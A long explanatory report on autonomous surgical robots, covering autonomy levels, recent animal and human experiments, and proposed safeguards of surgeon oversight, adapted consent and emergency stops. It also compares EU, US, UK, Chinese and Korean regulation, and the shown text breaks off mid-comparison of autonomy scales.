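# Human oversight, patient consent and emergency safeguards for autonomous surgical robots

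## What surgical robots can now do alone, and three ways proposed to govern them

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments or a camera in or on a patient's body. Most surgical robots in hospitals are teleoperated: a surgeon at a console moves two hand controls, and the instruments reproduce those movements inside the patient. The best known is da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. According to Medical Brief's *AI surgical robot performs gallbladder op autonomously* (2025), surgeons have used it in more than 12 million procedures since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved it in 2000.

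An autonomous surgical robot performs at least one surgical action on a patient without a person guiding each movement. A surgeon may still plan, approve and watch the action. Steering a camera does not count as a surgical action. In September 2025 Ricardo Funke, chief of surgery at a clinic in Santiago, Chile, removed a gallbladder without a human assistant, using software that tracked the instruments and moved the camera to follow them. Funke still did the operating (Reuters, *AI-guided cameras make solo surgery possible in step towards surgical automation*, 2025).

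Autonomous robots have milled bone and harvested hair follicles for years. Newer software, trained on recordings of operations, can clip and cut soft tissue. Surgeons, engineers and ethicists have proposed three kinds of safeguard for such machines: duties of human oversight, patient consent adapted to what the machine decides, and means to stop the machine and finish the operation without it.

### Six levels of autonomy

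Surgeons and engineers usually describe surgical robots by level of autonomy, a grade from 0 to 5 for how much of an operation the robot plans and performs itself. The scale below follows *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which starts at level 1, and *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025), which adds level 0.

| Level | Who does what | A real machine |
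|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything | None among the robots Lee and colleagues graded |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls the instruments continuously, with the robot's help | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot runs preprogrammed movements for one specific task | CorPath GRX, which helps steer instruments through blood vessels |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under a surgeon's eye | TSolution One, which mills bone in hip and knee surgery |
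| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes a plan, carries it out and changes it as the operation unfolds, with a surgeon overseeing | None |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot operates without human help | None |

The largest jump lies between levels 2 and 3. Khanna and colleagues call level 2 robots "enhancers", because they improve what a surgeon does, and level 3 robots "performers", because they carry out a procedure with no surgeon directing the motion in real time. TSolution One shows what that means in practice. Its software designs a procedure to fit the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, works in a similar way. The surgeon first defines the cross-section of the prostate, the angle and depth of the jet and the outline of the tissue to remove, and the machine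 cannot cut outside those limits. (Khanna and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 3, Lee and colleagues at level 2.)

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in FDA databases and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots that gained new functions in that period. On this scale, 42 of them (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. The three at level 3 were a robot that positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies, a robot that extracts hair follicles for transplant, and TSolution One.

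Only 19 of the 49 robots came with data from clinical testing, including all three level 3 robots. Only two manufacturers had told the FDA that their robots used machine learning, in both cases for supporting tasks such as steering the camera, taking measurements or matching the patient's position to a scan. The robots that cut by themselves mostly follow a plan made before cutting starts. Lee and colleagues observe that the makers of these robots manage the risk by having the surgeon review and choose what the robot will do. This works tolerably for a bone that stays where the scan showed it, because the surgeon can review a complete plan. It is much less clear what a surgeon would review when software produces the movements a few seconds at a time.

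The count ends in December 2023, and the better-known clearances since then have been for new uses and features of robots that a surgeon controls. Quast reports in *No Hands on Deck* that Intuitive secured FDA clearance in January 2026 for several heart procedures with its da Vinci 5. In September 2026 the company announced European clearance for that robot's force feedback, which lets the surgeon feel how hard the instruments press. MicroPort MedBot's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* says that China's regulator approved a version of the company's Toumai robot for remote operations in April 2025. Operating remotely does not make the robot more autonomous. Nordqvist (2026) concludes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control the operation in today's hospitals. That is a fair summary for the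 soft organs of the abdomen and chest, but robots that mill bone or cut prostate tissue with a waterjet are exceptions.

### From stitching bowel to clipping a bile duct

Soft tissue is harder for a robot to operate on than bone because it stretches, slides and moves with every breath. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, was the first machine to make real progress with it. Axel Krieger, now at Johns Hopkins University, developed the robot with colleagues to sew together two cut ends of bowel, a job in which uneven stitches can leak. The latest version has one arm for the suturing tool and another for two cameras. A neural network follows near-infrared markers on the bowel to track how the tissue shifts. The robot times its movements to the animal's breathing, and a force sensor regulates the tension of the thread. The surgeon can choose between suture plans and modify them before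 the robot starts.

STAR's results were good but uneven. In four pigs, it placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did, according to the review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, reports that 66.28% of stitches in tests on living animals were correct at the first attempt. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, which compares STAR with Krieger's next robot, says that STAR depended on specially marked tissue, a highly controlled setting and a fixed plan.

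The next robot, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), did not use the markers or the fixed plan. It runs on a learned policy, a control program trained on recorded operations that turns camera images and other inputs into robot movements. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on one part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the two tubes that connect the organ to the body. They used a da Vinci robot, controlled by the software instead of a surgeon.

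SRT-H consists of two programs. Every three seconds, the upper program takes the five latest images from the camera inside the body and produces the next step in words (for example, to place the second clip on the left tube), a yes-or-no signal for whether something has gone wrong, and a correction in words, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera. If something has gone wrong, the lower program receives the correction; otherwise it receives the step. It combines that instruction with images from the main camera and from cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about the next two seconds of movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, SRT-H was trained on about 17 hours of recordings of people operating on 34 gallbladders taken from pigs. In some recordings, the operators deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers,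 and then showed how to recover.

Recovery matters because small error rates add up. If each of the 17 steps succeeded 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole sequence would run without an error only about 84 times in 100 (0.99^17). The team therefore built the robot to detect and correct its mistakes. In one video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the upper program redirects it to a single tube.

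The robot completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders that were not used in its training. It paused while people loaded the clips and changed the tools, and it worked about 41% more slowly than an expert surgeon, though with smoother and shorter movements. The upper program chose the right next step 97% of the time and recognised whether a correction was necessary 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction only 70% of the time. These errors were tolerable in the laboratory because the program could choose again three seconds later, but a wrong cut cannot be fixed that way. The organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot still worked when the team splashed the tissue with red dye to imitate blood, but dye changes only how the tissue looks. Eight successes are also too few to establish how rarely the robot fails, which matters when a regulator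 has to decide on first use in patients.

The Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot says it took the next step, operating on a living animal, on 24 December 2025. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* repeats the company's statement that a Toumai robot clamped and cut the bile duct of a 30 kg pig, carried out 88% of the procedure correctly at the first attempt and corrected itself for the rest. Surgeons supervised throughout and could have intervened at any stage. The company's results announcement to investors briefly confirms the experiment but gives no success rates, and Quast found no peer-reviewed paper on it. These sources are decent evidence that the operation took place but thin evidence of how well it went. A fumbled grasp and a clip on the wrong duct would lower the 88% figure in the same way, so it doesn't show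 how serious the errors were, which a hospital would most want to know. MedBot cautioned that the result is not direct evidence of safety in humans, and said that the system had not entered human trials and was not approved anywhere for autonomous surgery on people.

MedBot called its experiment a world first, which holds only on a narrow reading. STAR had sewn bowel in live pigs years earlier. A team at CUHK, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, announced in August 2025 that its robot had pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal, using a control program that had practised in a simulator. (Researchers have also removed the appendix from live rabbits by robot, an experiment that belongs with the discussion of emergency stops.)

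The case for autonomy in eye surgery rests on precision. ARISE, a robot from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, injects drugs under the retina or into its veins, where the surgeon's view is restricted and depth is hard to judge. It locates the needle by combining several camera views with readings from other sensors. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers develop eye surgery robot* (2026) reports that all of the injections in animal tests succeeded. Quast reports that ARISE also cut positioning errors by 79.87% compared with injection by hand and by 54.61% compared with a teleoperated robot. An injection is a narrower task than a gallbladder operation, with one target to reach and nothing to cut, but the smaller errors are a reason a patient might want the robot to do it.

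People have now undergone partly automated eye surgery. In October 2025 the surgeon Uday Devgan performed the first robotic cataract operations on humans, using Horizon Surgical Systems' Polaris robot to replace the clouded lens of the eye. Guttman Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports ten cases. Devgan controlled the robot fully in five of them. In the other five he controlled it for part of the operation and only supervised the rest, while software analysed images of the eye and guided the arms. He reported no complications. Ten operations described by the surgeon who performed them cannot settle whether the method is safe, and the account doesn't specify which steps the robot took under supervision alone. Devgan expects that supervising surgeons may one day sit a few thousand miles from the patient, which would make it much harder to step in by hand.

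One much-publicised experiment does not belong in this series because surgeons teleoperated the robots. In July 2026 a team of engineers and surgeons reported in *Nature* that two humanoid robots had taken part in gallbladder removals on live animals, which ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) identifies as pigs. In one operation a single robot worked with a human assistant, and in the other two robots worked side by side. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely in both, as the title of UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* indicates, so despite their human form the robots had less autonomy than a bone mill.

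### A robot that clips and cuts

Gallbladder removal is a useful case for thinking about safeguards. Surgeons in the United States perform it about 700,000 times a year, and both SRT-H and MedBot's robot attempted its most delicate part.

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. The cystic duct connects it to the common bile duct, the main channel that carries bile from the liver to the gut. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder in a keyhole operation, the surgeon clears away the fat and scar tissue around the cystic duct and artery, closes each with clips, cuts between the clips, and peels the gallbladder off the liver.

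Clipping and cutting take little time but carry much of the danger, because other vital ducts and vessels run close by. In an inflamed or scarred abdomen, the common bile duct can look very like the cystic duct. A surgeon who clips and cuts it by mistake blocks the flow of bile from the liver to the gut, and the patient may need major reconstructive surgery. A badly placed clip on the artery can let it bleed, and the blood then hides the surrounding anatomy. Surgeons can often remove or replace a misplaced clip, but they cannot undo a cut. Under a rule known as the critical view of safety, they cut nothing until they have cleared the area well enough to see that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder.

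Suppose a hospital acquires a robot for this part of the operation. The surgeon makes the incisions, clears the tissue and exposes the duct and the artery. The robot then works alone under a learned policy like SRT-H. On each tube, it places two clips on the side that will stay in the body and one on the gallbladder side, then cuts between them. A nurse loads the clips. A supervising surgeon, who is responsible for watching the robot and can stop it or take over, sits at the console with the same view as the robot's main camera. When both tubes are cut, the surgeon takes the instruments back and removes the gallbladder. No robot is approved to do this in a patient. Each of the robot's tasks has a counterpart in the SRT-H experiment, but here the robot would also have to work on a patient who is breathing and can bleed.

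### Three safeguards

Human oversight should prevent the robot from acting on a mistake that a competent surgeon would have caught. An oversight requirement is a written rule on who watches the robot, what they must see and approve, and what they can stop. For the gallbladder robot, the rule might require the surgeon to confirm which tube is the duct before the robot places the first clip and again before it cuts. Such a rule changes the surgeon's job. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that surgeons will move towards supervision and coordination, and warns that decisions made by a model could leave a team unsure who is in charge. People also tend to check a machine less after watching it get things right repeatedly. This is called automation bias, and it could lead a supervising surgeon to miss a later mistake.

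Adapted consent addresses a different wrong, in which a patient discovers after an operation, even a successful one, that a machine made decisions the patient believed a surgeon would make. A patient who signs for a "robotic" operation may reasonably picture a surgeon at the controls, since that is what the word has meant for two decades. Khanna and colleagues hold that patients must be told accurately, before they agree, what an autonomous system can do, what its risks are and how involved the operator will be. Some proposals also call for tiered consent, which lets a patient agree to some things and refuse others. For example, a patient might let the robot place the clips but want the surgeon to make the cuts.

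Emergency safeguards are meant to keep a fault from causing an injury or making one worse. The simplest is the emergency stop, a control that halts the robot at once, whatever its program is doing. Stopping can itself cause harm. If the robot stops with its jaws half closed on an artery, opening them may start a bleed and holding them shut may tear the vessel, so designers have to consider the patient's anatomy when they choose the safe state, the condition the robot enters after a stop. The next safeguard is the takeover, in which the surgeon takes control from the robot. If the robot has failed, the team must undock it (detach its arms and instruments from the patient and move it away) and convert to open or ordinary keyhole surgery. Khanna and colleagues call for protocols for that conversion and for training surgeons to recognise a robot's errors and take over.

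The safeguards depend on each other more than separate policies for each would suggest. A surgeon who sees the robot reaching for the wrong duct can prevent the cut only if the stop works before the blades close, and even a perfect stop is of little use if nobody is watching or the screen does not show the error. Consent depends on both. When a surgeon tells a patient "I will be watching and can take over at any moment", that is true only if someone has shown that surgeons notice errors in time and that the handover works. A patient's consent also affects what the handover must do. If a patient accepts the robot's clips but refuses its cuts, the operation needs two planned takeovers, one for each tube, and the robot has to be able to hand over at exactly those points with the clips in place and the instruments steady.

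## What regulators already require, and what they leave undefined

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses, contains the most detailed legal duty to oversee AI in medical devices. Those duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The United States has no general oversight duty, and the FDA decides device by device what a manufacturer must prove. Neither the EU nor the United States specifies how quickly a supervising surgeon must be able to step in.

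### What Article 14 demands of manufacturers

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a surgical robot these are normally the manufacturer and the hospital. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a manufacturer could easily foresee a surgeon taking a phone call while the robot is placing clips.

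The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. Before selling the robot, the manufacturer must identify which measures it will build in, where that is technically feasible, and which the hospital must carry out. For the hypothetical gallbladder robot, the manufacturer might build in a pause before each cut and require the hospital to keep the supervising surgeon at the console. A hospital committee can therefore ask for the list of measures before it buys. If the list is vague, the manufacturer probably hasn't worked out how oversight should work.

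Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | For the gallbladder robot | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour | The surgeon knows which anatomy the robot has handled in tests, and can see which tube it is approaching | How much the surgeon must know and what the screen must show |
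| Remain aware of automation bias | Training warns the surgeon that ten good clips do not guarantee the eleventh | Whether awareness is enough, or surgeons must show that they still catch errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | The surgeon can tell which tube the robot has identified as the cystic duct | What counts as output when the robot produces movements |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon can refuse a clip or place it by hand | What to do about an action that nobody can reverse |
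| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | The surgeon can stop the clip applier before it closes | How fast the stop must work and which state is safe |

Parts of this list suit administrative decisions better than surgery. A surgeon cannot reverse a cut the way a bank can reverse a refused loan, so a manufacturer that takes the override provision seriously has to give the surgeon a warning and enough time to act on it. The provision on automation bias is also written mainly for systems that make recommendations, although its wording covers robots too.

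Article 14 is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 14 has no such rule for irreversible surgical steps, but a hospital could adopt a similar check by having the surgeon and an assistant each confirm that the robot has the right duct before it cuts.

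### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority is easy to overlook. A trainee who has to ask a senior colleague before pressing the stop button may be unable to oversee the robot, however well trained.

The hospital must also follow the instructions for use and monitor how the robot performs. If it has reason to think that the robot may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the manufacturer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the robot's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at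 least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months looks short for gallbladder surgery, because a damaged bile duct can narrow slowly and cause symptoms much later. A hospital that deleted the logs after six months could lose the best record of what the robot did.

Article 26 does not specify how many operations a supervising surgeon must have watched, how often training must be repeated or how many robots one surgeon may oversee at once. Hospitals may decide how to organise their staff to carry out the manufacturer's measures. Unless the manufacturer's instructions rule it out, one hospital could keep a surgeon at the console throughout an operation, another could have one surgeon watch two operating rooms, and both could claim to comply.

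### Why surgical AI counts as high-risk, and from when

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system in a medical device is high-risk if it is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the device before sale. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies carry out these assessments under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the main EU law on medical devices. Only low-risk devices are exempt, so most surgical AI is automatically high-risk.

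In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to narrow its definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes software that serves only convenience, user assistance or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The gallbladder robot's control program plainly still counts as a safety component. Software that only steers a camera is harder to classify. Its maker might call it user assistance, but a camera that swings away while the surgeon is cutting beside an artery could endanger the patient.

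The MDR already requires a manufacturer to manage the robot's risks and show with clinical evidence that it is safe and performs as intended. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, logs and human oversight. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points out that one integrated assessment procedure covers both laws. Under the amending regulation, notified bodies that already assess medical devices can also check the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

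The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26, so the MDR remains the main European law on the robot's safety until then.

A robot model already lawfully on the market when the duties begin may stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to certify an early version and leave it unchanged, even though engineers would normally improve a learned policy by retraining it. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. State-run hospitals should check whether this includes their robots.

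The Commission may narrow some AI Act duties before they apply. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law already protects people equally well. (Orrick gives 2028, but the Official Journal has 2027.) The Commission may limit Article 14 this way, but not Article 26.

### The proposal to put device law first

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023, would simplify the MDR and make it the main framework for AI in medical devices. To do this, it would move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly to products under Section B. The Commission would instead have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed rules under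 the MDR, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains in *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

Manufacturers have argued for this to avoid meeting similar requirements twice. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, Parliament supported a single pathway during the negotiations on the 2026 amendments, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both laws in parallel and prevailed. Gleiss Lutz concluded in May 2026 that the move would not happen. But the proposal to reform the MDR was still pending, and MedTech Europe focused on that instead.

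Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, objected that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December, and the association again warned, in *Medizinprodukte*, of weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, so the warning calls for some caution, but that doesn't make it wrong. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Until then, hospitals and manufacturers should plan for the AI Act as it stands.

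The move might change little for manufacturers, since Team-NB expected the same requirements to reappear in the MDR. The hospital's duty to appoint a competent overseer is less secure. When lawmakers moved industrial machinery to Section B in July 2026, they told the Commission to carry a list of AI Act requirements over into machinery law. The list includes Article 14, which requires manufacturers to make oversight possible, but not Article 26, which contains the hospital's duty. If lawmakers treat medical devices the same way, the manufacturer's obligation will remain, but the hospital's could disappear unless they write it into another law.

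### The American routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). Most surgical robots are in class II and reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer compares its robot with a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show that the new robot is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. A new device with no suitable predicate goes into class III automatically, even if its risk is modest.

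The De Novo route lets a new kind of device with low or moderate risk avoid class III. The FDA creates a new device type and attaches special controls, which are binding conditions for every device of that type. Later manufacturers can use the first device as a predicate. AquaBeam, the robot that cuts prostate tissue with a water jet, took this route in 2017. Its special controls require clinical testing, animal tests showing that the jet does not injure neighbouring tissue, and physician training in how to override or stop the cutting.

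Devices that stay in class III need premarket approval. The manufacturer has to provide valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA must also approve later changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

Software that changes after sale fits none of these routes well, so in 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a plan for future changes in advance. In this predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, how it will develop and test the change, and the change's benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The maker of the gallbladder robot might get approval to retrain the program on more recordings, provided that the new version passes the same tests as the old one. Letting the robot operate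 on inflamed gallbladders for the first time would be a much bigger change, and the manufacturer would probably have to file a new application.

The FDA finalised its guidance on change plans for AI in December 2024. In January 2025 it published a broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers what manufacturers should submit about data, the model, the user interface, testing and monitoring after sale. A final version may have replaced the draft, so manufacturers would need to check before relying on it. Both documents apply to AI in devices generally, from image-reading software to robots, and neither sets a standard for supervising a robot that performs surgery.

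### Predicate creep and the case for class III

Critics of 510(k) clearance worry about predicate creep, in which each device resembles the one before it but the latest has little in common with the first. Surgical autonomy could grow this way. One manufacturer adds software that steadies the surgeon's hand. The next version marks the cystic duct on the screen, a later one moves the clip applier to the marked spot, and another closes the clip when the surgeon presses a pedal. Eventually a version closes the clip without the pedal. Each step looks small, yet the FDA would have cleared a robot that chooses and clips a duct through a series of comparisons that began with a robot that does neither. In a 2011 review requested by the FDA, an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not establish whether a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing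 the process.

Putting every autonomous surgical robot in class III would break the chain, because each robot would need its own evidence. The strongest reason to do this for the gallbladder robot is that special controls work only when the FDA knows which tests would show that the risks are under control. Engineers can test a milling robot by measuring how far its cut strays from the plan, but nobody yet knows how many operations, on which patients, would be enough to show that a learned policy is safe in a scarred abdomen. European device law similarly puts treatment devices, such as closed-loop systems, in its highest class if they contain a diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage the patient. Lawyers could argue over whether recognising a cystic duct counts as a diagnosis under this rule.

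Defenders of the existing routes reply that the FDA can already demand enough evidence. Under the test for 510(k) clearance, it can refuse a comparison between the gallbladder robot and da Vinci if the new robot raises a different question of safety. Whether the machine can tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct is surely such a question, since the FDA does not have to ask it when a surgeon controls the instruments. The record offers some support, as all three level 3 robots in the review by Lee and colleagues came with clinical data, though most of the less autonomous ones did not. AquaBeam's special controls show that the FDA can impose clinical testing in class II as well. Congress has also closed one path for predicate creep by letting manufacturers use as a predicate only the version of a device that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not a version later changed under a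 change plan.

The defenders are right about the FDA's powers, but three robots that position needles, harvest hair and mill bone give little basis for predicting how it will treat soft-tissue surgery. Class III seems the better starting point for the first robot that clips and cuts by itself, since the published evidence for the closest real system consists of bench tests on eight organs. The FDA could move later robots into class II once it knows what to test. A drawback of class III is that premarket approval shields manufacturers from many lawsuits under state law, so patients could gain better evidence but lose a route to compensation.

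### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates surgical robots under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Manufacturers must control risks and monitor their devices after sale, and the monitoring rules in Great Britain became stricter in June 2025. The regulations do not require a hospital to appoint someone to oversee an AI system, so this is left to ordinary hospital governance and professional standards.

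China regulates hospitals more directly. Its medical products regulator puts robots that control surgical instruments in class III, the highest class, and approves them at national level. The health ministry separately lists robot-assisted surgery as a restricted technology, under the name "artificial intelligence-assisted treatment". Hospitals may offer it only if their staff, facilities and training meet set conditions. Despite the name, officials wrote those conditions for robots controlled by a surgeon. They could add conditions for supervising an autonomous robot without creating a new kind of rule.

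South Korea comes closest to the European approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats AI in medical devices as "high-impact" and requires humans to manage and supervise it. Like Article 14, the law states this duty in general terms.

### Oversight when decisions take seconds

A 2026 commentary in *JAMA Surgery* criticized existing rules as too abstract for the operating room. According to *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (Singer, 2026), the commentary argued that neither the FDA's framework nor the AI Act clearly defines human oversight where people must make decisions in seconds.

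The wording of the rules supports the complaint. Article 14 requires a way to stop the robot but sets no maximum delay, and Article 26 requires a competent overseer but doesn't require proof that the overseer can react in time. AquaBeam's special controls require training in how to stop the jet but set no time limit for stopping it. IEC TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy, offers guidance on managing the risks, but technical reports of this type contain no binding requirements.

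Regulators have already set such a number for cars. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to bring itself to a stop. Ten seconds would not work as a general rule for surgery, since SRT-H generates only about two seconds of movement at a time and a clip applier can close in less. A surgical rule would need different times for different actions, or a pause before dangerous ones to give the surgeon time to intervene.

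Article 14 already requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. If surgeons at the console cannot recognise a wrong approach and stop it before the cut, the manufacturer has not met that requirement on any sensible reading, however prominent the stop button is. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom made a related point when they jointly advised developers of medical AI to focus on how well the person and the software perform together. However, manufacturers have no agreed way to show that they have met the Article 14 requirement.

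*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the gallbladder robot has a stop button and that the surgeon has a training certificate. In an experiment, researchers would have the robot head for the common bile duct in a simulator and count how many surgeons stopped it in time. Only the experiment addresses the complaint in *JAMA Surgery*. Stopping a wrong cut is a critical task, and the FDA already advises manufacturers to test such tasks with representative users, normally at least 15 from each user group, so the experiment need not wait for new law. Testing 15 surgeons could reveal a badly designed screen, but that is too few to measure how often a supervisor misses a rare error.

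### Who should write the missing rules

The *JAMA Surgery* commentary argues that surgeons should lead in setting the rules. Otherwise, as Singer reports the argument, engineers, hospital administrators and regulators will set them, leaving surgeons with uneven training, fading skills and blame for errors they could not control. The critical view of safety, a rule that a surgeon devised in the 1990s, is a good precedent. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons teaches it as part of a programme to prevent bile duct injuries. Unlike Article 14, the rule is concrete enough for a colleague to check on a screen. But professional societies cannot force a manufacturer to build a pause into its robot, nor can they keep an unsafe robot off the market.

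Regulators have started to fill the gap with guidance. AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, has published a guideline on Article 14 for high-risk systems generally. The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to ask European standards bodies for standards that serve both the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR. Response times and test methods would fit better in those standards than in the Act, which also covers hiring and credit scoring. A manufacturer that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, so the committee that drafts it will have real influence. Seeking a seat on that committee is probably the best first step for surgeons who want to shape the rules.

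Singer, a commentator at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, rejects the idea that either group should be in charge. Singer argues that central gatekeepers slow innovation and protect established interests, and that surgeons would do the same. Singer cites laws that restrict what nurse practitioners may do and laws that let existing hospitals block new ones. Singer's alternative is based on patients' freedom to accept or decline AI-assisted care. Manufacturers would be responsible for defects in their systems, and clinicians for the decisions they control. Developers would face strict rules against misrepresentation, and failures would have to be reported openly. Specialty societies and private organisations could certify robots, but none would have a monopoly or the power to keep a robot from patients.

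Parts of this proposal make sense whatever one thinks of regulators. Open reporting of failures would help hospitals, which now have little information to rely on, and a surgeon should not be blamed for a cut that no human could have stopped. But Singer's rule on responsibility depends on knowing which decisions the surgeon controlled. If the robot clips the wrong duct 1.5 seconds after its first visible mistake, a court has to decide whether a competent surgeon could have prevented it. The court would need the same reaction-time evidence that Singer's critics want before approval, but would ask for it only after a patient had been injured. Patients would also need that evidence to choose between robots, and private certifiers would need it to compare them.

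In a workable division of labour, surgeons would specify when the robot must wait and which errors a supervisor must catch. Manufacturers would test whether surgeons catch those errors, and regulators would refuse to approve robots without the test results. Hospitals will have to make some of these decisions before any standard exists, starting with what the supervising surgeon must see and approve at each step.

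## Writing an oversight requirement for each task the robot performs

A rule that bases supervision on a robot's level of autonomy, such as requiring one surgeon in the room for a level 3 robot and two for a level 4 robot, would soon become unworkable because experts put the same machine at different levels. A single robot also performs some steps that need close supervision and others that need hardly any.

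### Why one level of autonomy is too coarse

The FDA review by Lee and colleagues found no surgical robot above level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that surgeons already use level 4 machines, including lasers that reshape the cornea and robots that mill bone. They describe the pacemaker as effectively level 5 because it senses, decides and acts for years without a clinician.

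*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) puts ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot, at level 2 autonomy, while *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) places it in a group that spans levels 3 and 4. The two papers also disagree on da Vinci, even though its instruments move only when the surgeon's hands do.

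| Graded by | Teleoperated robots such as da Vinci | Robots that mill bone |
|---|---|---|
| Ficuciello and colleagues | 0 | 2 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 | 3 |
| Gumbs and colleagues | 1 | 4 |
| Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues | 2 | 3 to 4 |

The definitions explain most of the spread. Gumbs and colleagues base their levels on who alters the tissue. If the machine removes the bone while the surgeon only supervises, they call that level 4, even when the machine follows a fixed program. Lee and colleagues base theirs on who makes the plan and who chooses it. A robot reaches their level 4 only if it both drafts and picks the plan, which the surgeon then approves, and could finish the procedure without help. The bone mill TSolution One leaves the choice to the surgeon, so it stays at level 3. A laser that runs a fixed program on settings the surgeon enters would probably be level 2 under Lee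 and colleagues' definitions, two levels below where Gumbs and colleagues put it.

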